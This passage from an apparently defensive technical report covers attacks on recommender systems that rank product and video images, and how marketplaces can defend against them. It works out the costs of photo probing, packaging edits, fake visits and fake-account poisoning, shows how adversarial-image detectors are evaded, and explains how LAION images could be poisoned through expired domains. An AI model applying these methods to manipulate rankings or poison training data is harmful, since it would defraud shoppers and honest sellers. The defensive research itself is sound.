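Two shorter variants, with 512 and 240 updates, would take 103 and 48 days. All of these target a single user. To reach a general audience, the attacker also opened 200 accounts, each with one item in its history, and tested 64 photos per step. Twenty steps need 1,280 updates, or 256 days.

Even these figures assume that the platform ranks every new photo before the seller replaces it. If a daily job computes the feature vectors, as at Taobao Shangou, the attacker gets a result only for the last photo of each day, and 640 updates take 640 days. The platform will also have retrained its ranker by then, so measurements from the first month may no longer apply to the current model.

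Fresh listings get around much of this. The 32 photos in a step don't depend on each other, so the attacker can list the same product 32 times and test one photo on each listing. Only the steps have to follow one another. With $S$ steps, $P$ photos per step, $L$ listings, $c$ photos per listing that the platform ranks each day, and a delay of $d$ days before a result appears, the attack takes about

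$$T \approx S\cdot\max\left(\frac{P}{cL},\; d\right)$$

With 32 listings, the attack takes 20 days if the platform computes vectors daily, and four days if it computes them immediately and allows five changes a day. The attacker would first have to measure where each listing ranks with the original photo, since the copies may not start at the same rank. Thirty-two nearly identical photos are also easy to detect, and the perceptual hashes that Walmart uses to remove duplicates would probably match them all. A limit on changes per account, or per group of matching photos, would therefore slow this attack much more than a limit per listing.

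An attacker who uses a public substitute model avoids the upload limit, because they do the searching on their own computer and upload only one finished photo. Liu and Larson's expert attack works this way, but it is much weaker than an attack with inside knowledge.

### Packaging edits chosen on another model

An attacker can choose edits to a video's cover and title offline and keep most of their effect. Wang and colleagues simulated a creator who tested up to 200 such edits to a new video against the ranker. Among viewers with no particular interest in the video, the best edits raised it by an average of 32.0 percentile points, which means it overtook 32% of the catalogue. When they chose the edit using a different model and never queried the target, the gain was still 24.0 points. Working offline also avoids the tests on the target, and 200 of those would take at least 40 days at five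 a day.

The creator also doesn't need to know much about the audience. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random words instead of captions and hashtags suited to the target viewers, the gain was 25.7 points. Most of the effect seems to come from finding any visible edit that the model scores too highly, though simply enhancing the picture produced no gain.

Percentile points somewhat overstate the attack's effect, since a video can overtake a third of the catalogue and still be far from the top. The share of target viewers with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. Still, one creator with one account can make the edit, and it survives the simulated re-encoding that removed nearly all of a pixel perturbation's effect. The route is much less attractive in Google's shopping listings because of the rule against promotional text.

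### Tampering with someone else's listing

Some attackers edit a rival's page instead of their own. In March 2024, an Ailessom stand mixer appeared on Amazon with an obscene title insulting the seller. According to Modern Retail's *A hijacked Amazon product page highlights a major third-party seller pain point* (2024), the page stayed up for more than 12 hours after people began sharing it.

The cause is unknown. Lesley Hensell, a consultant to Amazon sellers, suggested it could be an angry employee, another merchant to whom Amazon gave more authority over the page, or someone with access to Vendor Central, the portal for companies that sell to Amazon wholesale. The outlet's sources thought Vendor Central was the most likely route, because its users can change other companies' listings more easily. Hensell said saboteurs buy dormant Vendor Central accounts and sell their services, and that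 her clients had received ransom demands of five bitcoins.

Most of this sabotage apparently targets text that shoppers never see. Another consultant, Jon Elder, described attackers adding keywords such as "pesticides" so that Amazon's filters take the page down. This is far simpler than corrupting an image, and it removes a competitor's product instead of lowering its rank.

An unnamed e-commerce head at a large brand told Modern Retail that a product page could now contain images from several other Vendor Central merchants, whereas previously only one other partner could add to it. If a recommender uses every image on the page, each of those merchants can influence the product's feature vector.

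Sellers on Amazon's forums also report swapped photos, though nobody has verified their claims. In *Someone has changed the images on one of my products*, a helmet seller found pictures of an old model on the public page while their seller account still displayed the correct ones. An alert that checks only the seller's copy would have missed this change. In *Assistance Needed to Remove Misleading Main Product Images*, Seller_GMDa6MxkJwkCv was the only active seller of an Easter product but couldn't remove pictures of something else, despite contacting support several times.

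Amazon has since made this route harder to use against some brands. Dickinson Wright's *Amazon Strengthens Brand Protection for Trademark Owners* describes Brand Catalog Lock, a 2025 feature that lets registered brand owners lock titles, images and descriptions against changes by unauthorised sellers. Sellers without a registered brand don't get this protection.

Access controls may not help if the attacker has an accomplice inside the company. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six people with conspiring to pay more than $100,000 in bribes to Amazon employees and contractors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees*, 2020). The indictment alleged that insiders suspended competitors' accounts and passed on information about internal algorithms, which helped the defendants flood rival listings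 with fake negative reviews. The announcement mentions no tampering with images. The case makes inside knowledge seem more plausible than Liu and Larson assumed, though a ranker's full parameters would be much harder to leak than a description of how it works.

All of these incidents involve account access, words, reviews or photos that people could see were wrong. Neither the incidents nor the attack studies include a documented case of someone using a perturbed image against a deployed recommender. Such an attack could have gone unnoticed, since the photo would look normal, but the only evidence for the threat so far comes from experiments on research datasets.

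### Fake visits on five live sites

Attacks with fake interactions have worked on live sites. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. A site can build such a list by counting how often people visit two items in the same session. Their script repeatedly opened an existing item and then the item they wanted to promote, until the second appeared in the first one's list.

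YouTube had published a formula for the similarity of two videos, $i$ and $j$:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\,w_j}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of joint visits, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are each video's total visits. Every candidate in the list for video $i$ has the same $w_i$, so candidates are ranked by $w_{ij}/w_j$, the share of their own visits that were joint visits with $i$. Suppose the last video on the list has 5,000 visits, of which 1,000 were joint. To outrank it, a new video with 50 visits needs $m$ fake joint visits such that $m/(50+m)>0.2$, so 13 are enough. New items need the fewest fake visits under this formula, although YouTube excluded videos with very few views.

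The team spent about a week estimating figures they couldn't see, then attacked for three weeks. They tried to promote 20 items and demote 20 others on each site. Their one computer made about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours on YouTube and eBay, and 3,000 on Amazon and Yelp. They disguised its address with a VPN that cost about $10 a month.

By the end, each promoted video appeared beside more than 200 others on average, which together had over 600,000 views. Promoted restaurants on Yelp appeared in more than 20 recommendation lists, and profiles on LinkedIn in about 15. The eBay attack used ten fake accounts because the site favoured visits by registered users. A smaller share of attempts succeeded there than on YouTube, which Yang, Gong and Cai attribute to YouTube displaying view counts while eBay hides them. In a simulation, showing view counts as ranges of 2,000 instead of exact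 numbers cut the effect by about 40%.

Demotion also worked, but it needed more fake visits because the attacker had to promote several other items to push one off a list. This gives an attacker who can't access a rival's page another way to hurt the rival.

Changes showed up in the lists after only 24 to 48 hours. On Amazon, the team could track only items that kept their "also viewed" list. Once an item had sold about five times within a certain period, Amazon replaced that list with one based on purchases, which would have forced the attacker to buy products. The study is nine years old and didn't test the deep-learning recommender that YouTube was then introducing, so its numbers are weak evidence about these sites today.

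### What fake accounts can do now

Many current recommenders learn from users' whole histories, so the attacker needs accounts with plausible histories. *IndirectAD* needs fake accounts equal to only 0.05% of users because it also promotes a second item, the trigger, which is easier to get recommended to the group the attacker wants to reach. The fake accounts' histories contain both items. The model learns to recommend the trigger to that group and to associate the attacker's product with the trigger. To choose the trigger and write the histories, the attacker trains a substitute model on part of the platform's interaction data, such as a public dataset.

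On Amazon book data, five fake accounts raised the top-20 hit rate in the target group from zero to 0.38%, and ten raised it to 1.14%. With an older injection attack using the same number of accounts, the rate stayed at zero. Every hit rate in the main comparison for books is a multiple of 1/1,050, which suggests a target group of 1,050 people. If so, five fake accounts put the promoted book in front of only four people and ten put it in front of 12, or about one person per fake account.

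The attack may also be easier to detect than it first appears. An established detector scored at most 0.22 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means it mostly rated the fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing its ranking would give at least 0.78, so a platform that tested the detector on known fake accounts could still use it. A simpler detector, which looks for unusual pairs of items, scored 0.72. Putting both items in only 30% of the fake histories lowered that score to 0.61, but also cut the hit rate from 0.74% to 0.40%.

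*AlignPoison*, published in October 2026, reports much larger effects on recommenders that use semantic IDs. Each of its fake histories ends with a popular item followed by the attacker's product. When these made up 0.5% of all histories, the top-10 hit rate rose by 36.7 percentage points for industrial supplies, 23.2 for short videos and 21.5 for office products.

Those figures count only histories that end with the popular item. In the industrial data, the most popular item of this kind accounts for about 6% of training interactions. If it is also the latest item for 6% of users, a rise of 36.7 points among them would be a little over 2 points across all users. That would still be a much larger share than *IndirectAD* reached, but the attack used ten times *IndirectAD*'s smallest share of fake data.

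The attacker chooses fake histories by sending short made-up ones to the recommender and reading the results. About 100 queries worked nearly as well as an unrestricted search (a rise of 22.5 points compared with 23.2 on the video data). An ordinary shop may not accept made-up histories directly, so the attacker may have to create them by browsing from real accounts. A detector set to flag 1% of honest users flagged at most 1.2% of the fake ones, which is hardly better than picking users at random.

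Accounts are the main cost of all these attacks. If their share of all users is what matters, a 0.05% share would mean 500 accounts on a site with a million users. An attacker who already has the accounts can add review photos at little extra cost, as in the VENOMREC attack by Guan and colleagues. Review photos are therefore more plausible as an addition to fake interactions than as a cheaper alternative.

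### The order depends on the feature

A platform should rank the routes separately for each feature that makes recommendations. In a short-video feed that ranks new uploads by cover and title, packaging edits come first because none of their cells scores above 1, while a perturbation that doesn't survive re-encoding gets a 2. In an "also viewed" list built only from visits, fake visits come first because changing a photo has no direct effect.

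Mercari's "visually similar items" feature compares feature vectors and ignores clicks, so an attacker can change where an item appears by altering its photo but not by using fake accounts. Editing the packaging is probably easier than perturbing the image, because the attacker can test perturbations only on the public version of Mercari's encoder. If those perturbations also work on Mercari's own version, the perturbed image's score of 2 for knowledge of the model no longer applies, and the two routes may be about equally easy.

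## Screening images when they are uploaded

Most of these routes start with a file that the platform can alter, reject or hold back before its encoder processes it. Cheap automatic checks should come first and human review last, since no large site can pay staff to look at every picture. The table gives one sensible order. Researchers have tested the steps individually, but nobody seems to have published a test of the whole sequence.

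| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | Fragile perturbations | Packaging edits, perturbations built to survive it | Very little, since platforms do it anyway |
| Image-policy checks | Overlays, borders, placeholder graphics | Perturbations, ordinary-looking edits | Honest sellers lose useful captions |
| Near-duplicate search | Copied photos, batches of probing photos | A single new photo | False matches between shops that share a manufacturer's photo |
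| Image-text consistency | Photos that don't fit their titles | Edits that keep picture and text in agreement | False alarms from vague titles |
| Perturbation detector | Perturbations like those it trained on | Packaging edits, attackers who know the detector | False alarms |
| Human review | Misleading pictures, odd account histories | Perturbations, if the reviewer sees only the photo | Wages and delay |

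### Re-encoding

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) explains that this rounding easily removes many perturbations because they consist of fine pixel noise.

In their short-video study, Wang and colleagues ran the most complete test of this on a recommender. They simulated a platform's processing with H.264 video compression, rescaling to a width of 540 to 1080 pixels, a crop to the shape of a phone screen half the time, and JPEG compression. They attacked a ranker built on SigLIP, the encoder family that Mercari uses. A pixel attack with full access to the model put 60 new videos in the top 500 for 91.5% of the target viewers. After the simulated processing, the figure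 fell to 0.6%, below the 1.5% that unedited videos reached in the study's main test.

The packaging edits described earlier still worked after the same processing. REAP, Wang and colleagues' search for such edits, combines captions, stickers cut from popular covers, recolouring, crops and added hashtags. It tries 120 random combinations, then makes 80 more tries at adjusting the position, size and colours of the best one. REAP runs each try through four random versions of the processing and averages the results, so it favours edits that still work after processing. The researchers then tested the winning edit on 1,000 viewers who were not part of the search.

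The main test covered 300 new videos, each promoted to fans of games, of anime, and of film and TV. The table gives the average rise in percentile points.

| | CLIP encoder | SigLIP encoder | SigLIP, with learned factors for established items |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | 34.3 | 32.0 | 19.3 |
| Same search with random words | 26.3 | 25.7 | 12.2 |
| REAP, among viewers outside the target groups | 26.2 | 25.6 | 9.3 |

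The random-word search is a control with the same number of tries. With SigLIP, using random words reduced REAP's 32.0-point gain by only 6.3 points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the words' meaning, as it would if REAP worked mainly by making the ranker treat a cooking video as one about gaming. An edit aimed at gaming fans also raised the video almost as much for other viewers, which fits this result.

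A list of banned words would do little against such an attack, because nearly any words will work if the attacker tries enough of them. The control does still use some information about the audience, though, since it apparently keeps the stickers and colours taken from covers that the target group likes. Stickers and colours each appear in fewer than half of REAP's winning edits.

A real creator would probably gain less than 32.0 points. REAP reads exact ranks for 500 viewers from the target group, which creators can rarely do, and the simulated system has no second ranking stage. Nobody judged whether the edited covers would look odd to a viewer. The researchers also simulated the processing and chose its ranges, so results could differ on a platform that compresses harder or crops differently. But the effect held on a second dataset. Against a ranker that reads frames as well as packaging,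 REAP gained 31.6 points there and 29.2 on the main dataset.

The comparison with the pixel attack is somewhat uneven, because REAP tested every edit through the processing beforehand, and Wang and colleagues don't describe doing the same for the pixel attack. The fall to 0.6% shows the result when an attacker ignores re-encoding, and an attacker who accounted for it might do better.

### Why compression did less in an earlier test

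Liu and Larson (2021) were more pessimistic about compression. They applied JPEG compression at five levels to 100 perturbed product photos. Separately, they reduced the bits per colour value from the usual eight to as few as two. They counted a defence as successful if it lowered an item's top-5 hit rate to the average for unaltered photos.

The insider attack met that standard in only one of twelve combinations of ranker, dataset and defence, however harsh the setting. The expert attack met it in eight, but two of those mean little because, for VBPR on Tradesy.com, the attack had already failed on these items before any compression, with a hit rate of 0.0009 against 0.0025 for the original photos. Liu and Larson add that the harshest settings leave hardly any of the product visible, and that a platform would have to apply them to honest photos too.

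Liu and Larson's standard is strict. On Amazon Men, the insider attack gave these items a hit rate of 0.36 for VBPR, compared with 0.0018 for the originals. A defence that removed 99% of the gain would leave a hit rate of about 0.0054, three times the original, and would count as a failure. Liu and Larson don't give the hit rates after compression, so compression may have removed much of the effect without meeting the standard. But the standard can't explain the whole disagreement, because the effect of the pixel attack in the short-video study probably fell far enough to meet it.

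The size of the perturbation may matter more. Liu and Larson let each pixel value change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is often visible. Wang and colleagues don't report their limit, but if it was small, as is common in such experiments, compression had much less to remove. The insider attack on VBPR had also worked well with weaker perturbations, but the compression test used only strong ones.

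The image processing also differed. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction leave every part of the picture in place, whereas rescaling and cropping shift the pixels that the attacker adjusted. Wang and colleagues applied several such operations in a row, and I expect that combination to disrupt the attack more than any one of them would.

Liu and Larson's rankers used AlexNet and similar image encoders from the early 2010s, while SigLIP is a decade newer, much larger, and trained on pictures with captions. Neither study shows which kind of encoder loses its sensitivity to a perturbation sooner. A platform can test this on its own system by running one attack at several strengths through its real upload process and recording the hit rate after each operation.

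Some perturbations survive ordinary processing when they are designed to. Much of the evidence comes from people who alter their own photos to protect them from misuse by AI. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) puts most of the change into the coarse and medium patterns that JPEG keeps, and the perturbation's structure remained after compression at quality 75 and 50. *MIRAGE* (2026) perturbs photos so that image-editing services refuse to edit them. At least 72% of the photos kept their protection in tests with compression, shrinking to half size, screenshots and crops. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), several other methods also put the perturbation into patterns that survive a platform's recompression.

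Attacks that weren't designed to survive compression vary widely in how well they do. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) compared three attacks that made a classifier mistake cats for dogs. After JPEG compression, most images from one attack still worked, but very few from the other two did. None of these studies involved a recommender, but their results are a reason not to rely on re-encoding alone.

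### Policy rules, duplicates and matching text

Policy checks look for things that a shopper or viewer would object to, and they are improving. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a video platform's moderation system that cut missed violations by 42.7% and wrongful removals by 37.0% compared with the previous system. At Kuaishou, another video platform, a moderation model reduced user reports by 20%, according to *VLM as Policy* (2025). Neither improvement would help much against REAP, because a harmless caption that the ranker overrates doesn't break any rules.

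A platform could ban text on covers, but an attacker could still use the title. When Wang and colleagues blurred all the text on covers before the encoder processed the images, REAP's gain fell only from 33.2 to 29.6 points on the videos they tested. In a smaller trial, cover text and hashtags each gained 15 to 20 points when used alone and about 30 when used together. A ban would also prevent honest creators from putting captions on their covers.

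Automatically marking down edited covers is worse. Wang and colleagues trained one model with a penalty for any rise in score after an edit, and it learned to lower the score of every cover that looked edited. An honest creator who repeated the video's title on the cover lost 39.6 percentile points. Wang and colleagues instead prefer Evidence-First Ranking, in which the ranker relies mainly on the video's frames.

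Near-duplicate search works best against attackers who need many versions of one picture, as in the probing attack. It would also catch a seller who copies a bestseller's photo. A hash of the whole picture would probably miss a small sticker cut from a popular cover, so the platform would have to compare parts of pictures, which takes more computing. Comparing parts would have limited benefit, because stickers appear in only 42% of REAP's winning edits, while captions appear in 94%.

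A consistency check compares the feature vector of an item's picture with that of its title or description. It should catch the crude attacks on encoders described earlier, such as a photo of an aeroplane with a caption about sheep. It is weaker against words inside the picture. Wang and colleagues note that CLIP treats written words as visual content, so writing "leather" across a photo of a plastic bag could make the photo match a false title more closely.

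Ordinary-looking edits, like those in *C3H* by Guan and colleagues, are even harder to catch. On the short-video data, these edits changed the similarity between picture and text by 0.002 on average. *C3H* tests three filters for unusual content, each set to reject 5% to 10% of honest items. None changed the attack's top-20 hit rate by as much as 0.004.

That result is better evidence about the filters than about the danger of the attack. Fifteen other attacks, including simple ones that only inserted fake interactions, raised the hit rate of the same nine videos from zero to between 0.16 and 0.20, compared with 0.27 for *C3H*. Perhaps almost any change was enough to raise the hit rate of these particular videos.

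### Detecting perturbations

The best-known defence built for recommenders first appeared in 2023. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, describe its current version, which has two parts. A denoising network learns from pairs of original and perturbed photos to reconstruct the original, and the ranker then reads the reconstruction. A detection network compares each uploaded photo $X$ with its reconstruction $T(X)$ and raises an alarm if their representations are too far apart:

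$$\lVert g(X)-g(T(X))\rVert_2 > 0.2$$

Here $g$ is the detection network. A clean photo should hardly change when the denoiser processes it, so a large distance suggests a perturbation.

The main experiment uses an attack that makes recommendations worse in general. A high hit rate is therefore good here. It measures how often a product that the user really chose comes in the top 10 when the ranker compares it with 100 random products. These are the results for VBPR on Amazon Men:

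| Photos | No defence | Denoised | Denoised, then randomly resized and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Perturbed in one step | 0.029 | 0.410 | 0.409 |
| Perturbed in many small steps | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.272 |

The defence has almost no effect on results for unmanipulated photos and removes nearly all of the one-step attack's effect. Against the stronger attack, it restores less than two-thirds of the original hit rate, and most of that recovery comes from random resizing and padding. A platform that rescales uploaded images may already have part of this protection.

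Yin and colleagues also report results for DVBPR, but these shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Every hit rate for DVBPR is about 1.112 times the matching one for VBPR, on both datasets and under every attack. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, and the paper doesn't explain it.

They also tested promotion attacks. At the highest strength, denoising reduced the average rise in an item's score from 7.13 to 0.32 for Liu and Larson's insider attack, and from 8.03 to 0.30 for the expert attack. These reductions are encouraging, but average scores can mislead, as they did for the insider attack on Tradesy.com. Hit rates for the promoted items would have been more informative.

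The detection network correctly classified 88% to 97% of photos, depending on the dataset and the strength of the perturbation. It also remained accurate on photos with harmless noise, which matters because honest sellers take grainy photos. When the researchers added random noise to clean photos from Amazon Fashion, the network was still 95% accurate, compared with 72% for an older detector called ADDITION. But half of the photos in the main detection test were perturbed, a very different mix from that on a real platform, and the training and test attacks came from the same two families.

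Newer detectors suit the encoders that platforms now use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with a fixed set of general text descriptions. They summarise the pattern of similarities in 43 numbers, some of which measure how the pattern changes when they shift or blur the image slightly. A small network then classifies the numbers as normal or abnormal. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) also compares images with a set of text descriptions, and its method requires no information about the attack or the model under attack.

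Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that their detector gave a perturbed image a higher suspicion score than a clean one 91% to almost 100% of the time when it had trained on the same kind of attack, and at least 90% of the time when it had trained on a different one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the attacker took the detector into account, the rate fell to between 77% and 86%. Four older detectors did worse under those conditions, at 62% to 78%. All the tests used small pictures of animals, vehicles and everyday objects, so results on product photos could differ.

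Detectors often fail in this way because attackers can take a detector's score into account when they alter an image. *Learning to Verify* (2026) therefore argues that evaluations should attack each detector directly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods and how a later team broke thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that informed attackers also got past most detectors for visible patches, although a few that use complex or random models held up better.

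A seller normally can't download the platform's detector, so real performance may lie between the two sets of figures. But the seller learns whether the platform accepted a picture, and could use that to search for one that passes. Delaying the decision or limiting how often an account can resubmit would slow the search.

Engineers should also test the detector on re-encoded images. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studied a different kind of detector, one for AI-generated images. Light JPEG compression weakened the perturbations slightly and helped the detectors a little, but heavier compression made the detectors themselves less accurate.

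### False alarms among a million uploads

Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000,000 pictures a day, of which 50 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious pictures and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The share of flagged pictures that are really malicious is

$$\frac{50\times 0.9}{50\times 0.9+999{,}950\times 0.01}=\frac{45}{45+9{,}999.5}\approx 0.45\%$$

Suppose a platform receives 50 malicious images in a day, and its detector catches 45 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms. At one minute per alarm, reviewing them all would take a person 167 hours. The figure of 50 is invented, since nobody knows how many malicious images platforms receive, but false alarms would far outnumber the malicious images caught for any small number.

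The published detectors would do worse than this example. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector caught 93% of perturbed images in one test at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day. The three filters that failed against *C3H* would reject 50,000 to 100,000 legitimate items. Computing time would be a smaller problem. At 30 milliseconds per image, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's full detector could process a million images in a little over eight hours on one data-centre graphics chip.

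Running a second check on the pictures flagged by the first reduces the number of alarms. Video platforms already moderate in two stages. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a small model that screens every video and passes only the risky ones to a larger model that needs more computation. In the example, if the second check confirms 80% of the malicious pictures it receives and 5% of the honest ones, it removes 95% of the false alarms but also loses 20% of the malicious pictures that the first check caught. Alternatively, the marketplace could screen only new sellers. If they upload 5% of all pictures and 30 of the 50 malicious ones, the marketplace would screen far fewer pictures but leave 20 malicious ones unscreened.

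| Rule | Malicious pictures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on every upload | 45 | 10,000 | 1 in 223 |
| Detector, then second check | 36 | 500 | 1 in 15 |
| Detector on new sellers only | 27 | 500 | 1 in 20 |
| New sellers only, then second check | 22 | 25 | 1 in 2 |

Adding the second check cuts review time from 167 hours a day to about nine, but nine more malicious pictures get through. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two detectors that use the same encoder may both flag the same grainy photos, and if the second cleared only half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 would remain. Combining an image detector with a check of the account's upload history would probably work better than combining it with another image detector.

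Under the rule for new sellers, the platform never examines the other 20 malicious pictures, and attackers can get around the rule by buying old accounts, as they reportedly already do on Amazon. The rule also delays only newcomers, whose items tend to be cold and most need their pictures to rank well. The platform could also use signed files and identity checks to decide which sellers to trust.

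Without a second check, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean picture in 22,000 if half of its alarms are to be real. Yin and colleagues' test used about 1,000 clean pictures, far too few to measure such a low rate. A platform can measure it by running the detector on several days of real uploads before acting on any alarm. Nearly all of those pictures will be clean, so the share flagged will be close to the false-alarm rate.

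A carefully perturbed image looks like an ordinary photo, so a reviewer who sees only the image will approve it. The review screen could also show the products the encoder places closest to the new image, the listing's earlier photos, and the account's recent uploads. If a shoe's nearest neighbours are all jeans, the reviewer has a reason to hold the image back.

Replacing a human reviewer with a multimodal model would save money. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) studies this substitution for judging whether videos are safe for advertisers. But such a model also uses an image encoder, and a perturbation that fools the recommender's encoder might fool the reviewer's too, especially if both started from the same public model.

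## Checking where images came from and removing bad ones from the model

An image can pass every screening step and still be found weeks later to have promoted an item unfairly. The platform then needs to know who uploaded it, whether the copy in the training data is the one moderators approved, and which models were trained on it. The platform can find out only if it kept a provenance record, which is stored evidence of who supplied a file, when, and whether it has changed since.

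Provenance checks can establish who supplied a file, whether it has changed since a given time, and whether it came from a camera, an editor or an image generator. Each check needs a different tool, and none shows whether the image will mislead a model, because a verified seller can sign a perturbed photo as easily as an ordinary one. Provenance mainly helps platforms identify attackers and find their images again.

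### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows how to make two files that share one. If the platform stores the hash $h=H(x)$ when it approves a file $x$, a training job can compute the hash of the file $x'$ it is about to read, and continue only if

$$H(x')=h$$

Re-encoding an image changes its hash, so one hash per listing isn't enough. The platform needs separate hashes of the file the seller sent, the stored copy moderators saw, and the resized copy the image encoder processed. It also needs to record which software version made each copy. With only the hash of the seller's file, an engineer can't tell whether the image the encoder processed came from that file.

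The perceptual hashes that platforms use to find duplicates can't confirm that a file is unchanged, because a perturbed photo may well have the same hash as the clean original. If a platform saves money by skipping review for any image whose hash matches that of an approved image, an attacker can get the clean photo approved and then upload the perturbed version.

### Files that change after approval

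When a merchant's product feed supplies image links, the platform may fetch the same link several times to moderate the image, compute its feature vector, and perhaps build a training set. Whoever runs the image server can supply a different picture each time.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could replace pictures in public training data. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and everyone who uses them has to download the pictures for themselves. Some of the domains in these lists have expired, so anyone can buy them and change what later users download. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 pictures. The researchers bought a few such domains for each dataset, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800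 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

Working on their own machines, researchers replaced 1,000 of the pictures in LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. In 60% of trials, the model put a chosen picture in the attacker's category. Earlier work by Carlini and Terzis assumed that the attacker also writes the captions. The newer result matters for product feeds because an outside image host may control a merchant's pictures but not the titles.

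Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a SHA-256 hash with every image's web address and discarding any image that no longer matches its hash. Six datasets adopted this, but three newer ones that they checked had no hashes. When images are hosted on other people's servers, the check also discards many harmless ones. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online, including many that a website had only resized or compressed. Carlini and colleagues considered perceptual hashes as a less strict check but rejected them because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match.

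A marketplace can avoid most of this problem by keeping its own copy of each image. Publishers of public datasets often can't do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, but a marketplace that displays product photos usually stores them anyway. It should fetch each image once, hash it, approve it, and make every later job read the stored copy. A new image at the same address then counts as a new submission.

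This would also prevent an attack based on timing. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles by editing each page just before it was copied. Similarly, if an encoder job fetches pictures at two every night, a seller could swap the photo at one and restore it at three. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying pages in random order or waiting before including new edits, since editors revert about 90% of vandalism within a day. Waiting would help less with product photos, because people wouldn't notice a perturbation.

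### Signed edit histories

Content Credentials is the main standard for recording what happened to an image file before it reached the platform. A hash made at approval doesn't cover this earlier history. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a signed record to the file, listing steps such as cropping, resizing or the use of AI. Later programs can add their own steps. If someone alters the picture with a tool that doesn't update the record, the signed record no longer matches the picture.

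According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a check has three main outcomes. "Valid" means the packet and picture are intact, although the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's list. The third outcome is that the checker finds no credentials. A C2PA white paper (2025) describes a similar list for the authorities that issue time stamps.

Adoption of C2PA credentials is growing from a low base. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025 and had certified 54 from 31 companies by mid-May 2026. More than 120 other companies were interested, and there was a queue to join. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher of the programme's two security levels. C2PA advises people to be cautious with files that lack credentials, which on a marketplace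 today would probably include nearly every upload.

Credentials are also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot or exporting the picture through a program that drops metadata removes them, and a platform's own re-encoding can too. The platform should check the original upload before re-encoding it and save the result with the original's hash. It could also sign the resized copy.

In case the metadata packet is stripped, C2PA combines it with an invisible watermark and a fingerprint computed from the pixels, either of which can lead back to the lost record. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or fake watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable. With item images, a fingerprint that still matches after compression may also match after a perturbation, and the platform would then attach the clean photo's history to the corrupted copy. Recovered credentials are therefore decent evidence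 of where a picture started, but they don't reliably show that it is unchanged.

An attacker who strips the credentials from a perturbed photo looks like most honest sellers, whose photos have no credentials either. If an attacker instead adds a misleading caption in a certified editor, the photo gets a "trusted" result and an accurate history. The World Privacy Forum points out in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that the standard doesn't aim to determine directly whether content is trustworthy, so these results aren't a flaw in it. The forum also notes that the risk of people losing control over personal information is acknowledged in C2PA's own documents. A private seller photographing a coat at home might reasonably care about that risk.

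### Checking who the seller is

EU and US law already require marketplaces to identify many of their sellers. Under Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a marketplace must collect a trader's name, contact details, identity document, payment account and any trade-register number before the trader can sell to consumers there. It must also make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable and complete. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires marketplaces to collect and verify bank, tax and contact details from high-volume sellers. These are sellers that have made at least 200 sales of new or unused goods, worth $5,000 or more in total, within a 12-month period in the past two years.

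These rules leave gaps where image attacks work best. A new seller with one cold item has no sales, so the US law doesn't apply yet. That law also doesn't cover used goods, and the EU rule doesn't cover private sellers, so much of the second-hand market falls outside both. The EU rule also exempts small platforms. Neither law requires anyone to check how a photo affects a ranking, and verifying a seller's identity doesn't help if someone steals the account and tampers with its listings.

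Payment details are probably the most useful trader information for a defender, because they can link accounts that otherwise look unrelated. But the EU rule requires platforms to delete this information six months after a trader leaves. Some recommenders train on several years of data, so a seller's poisoned images can still be in the training data after the platform has deleted the seller's details. Where privacy law permits, the platform should record which accounts were linked before it deletes those details.

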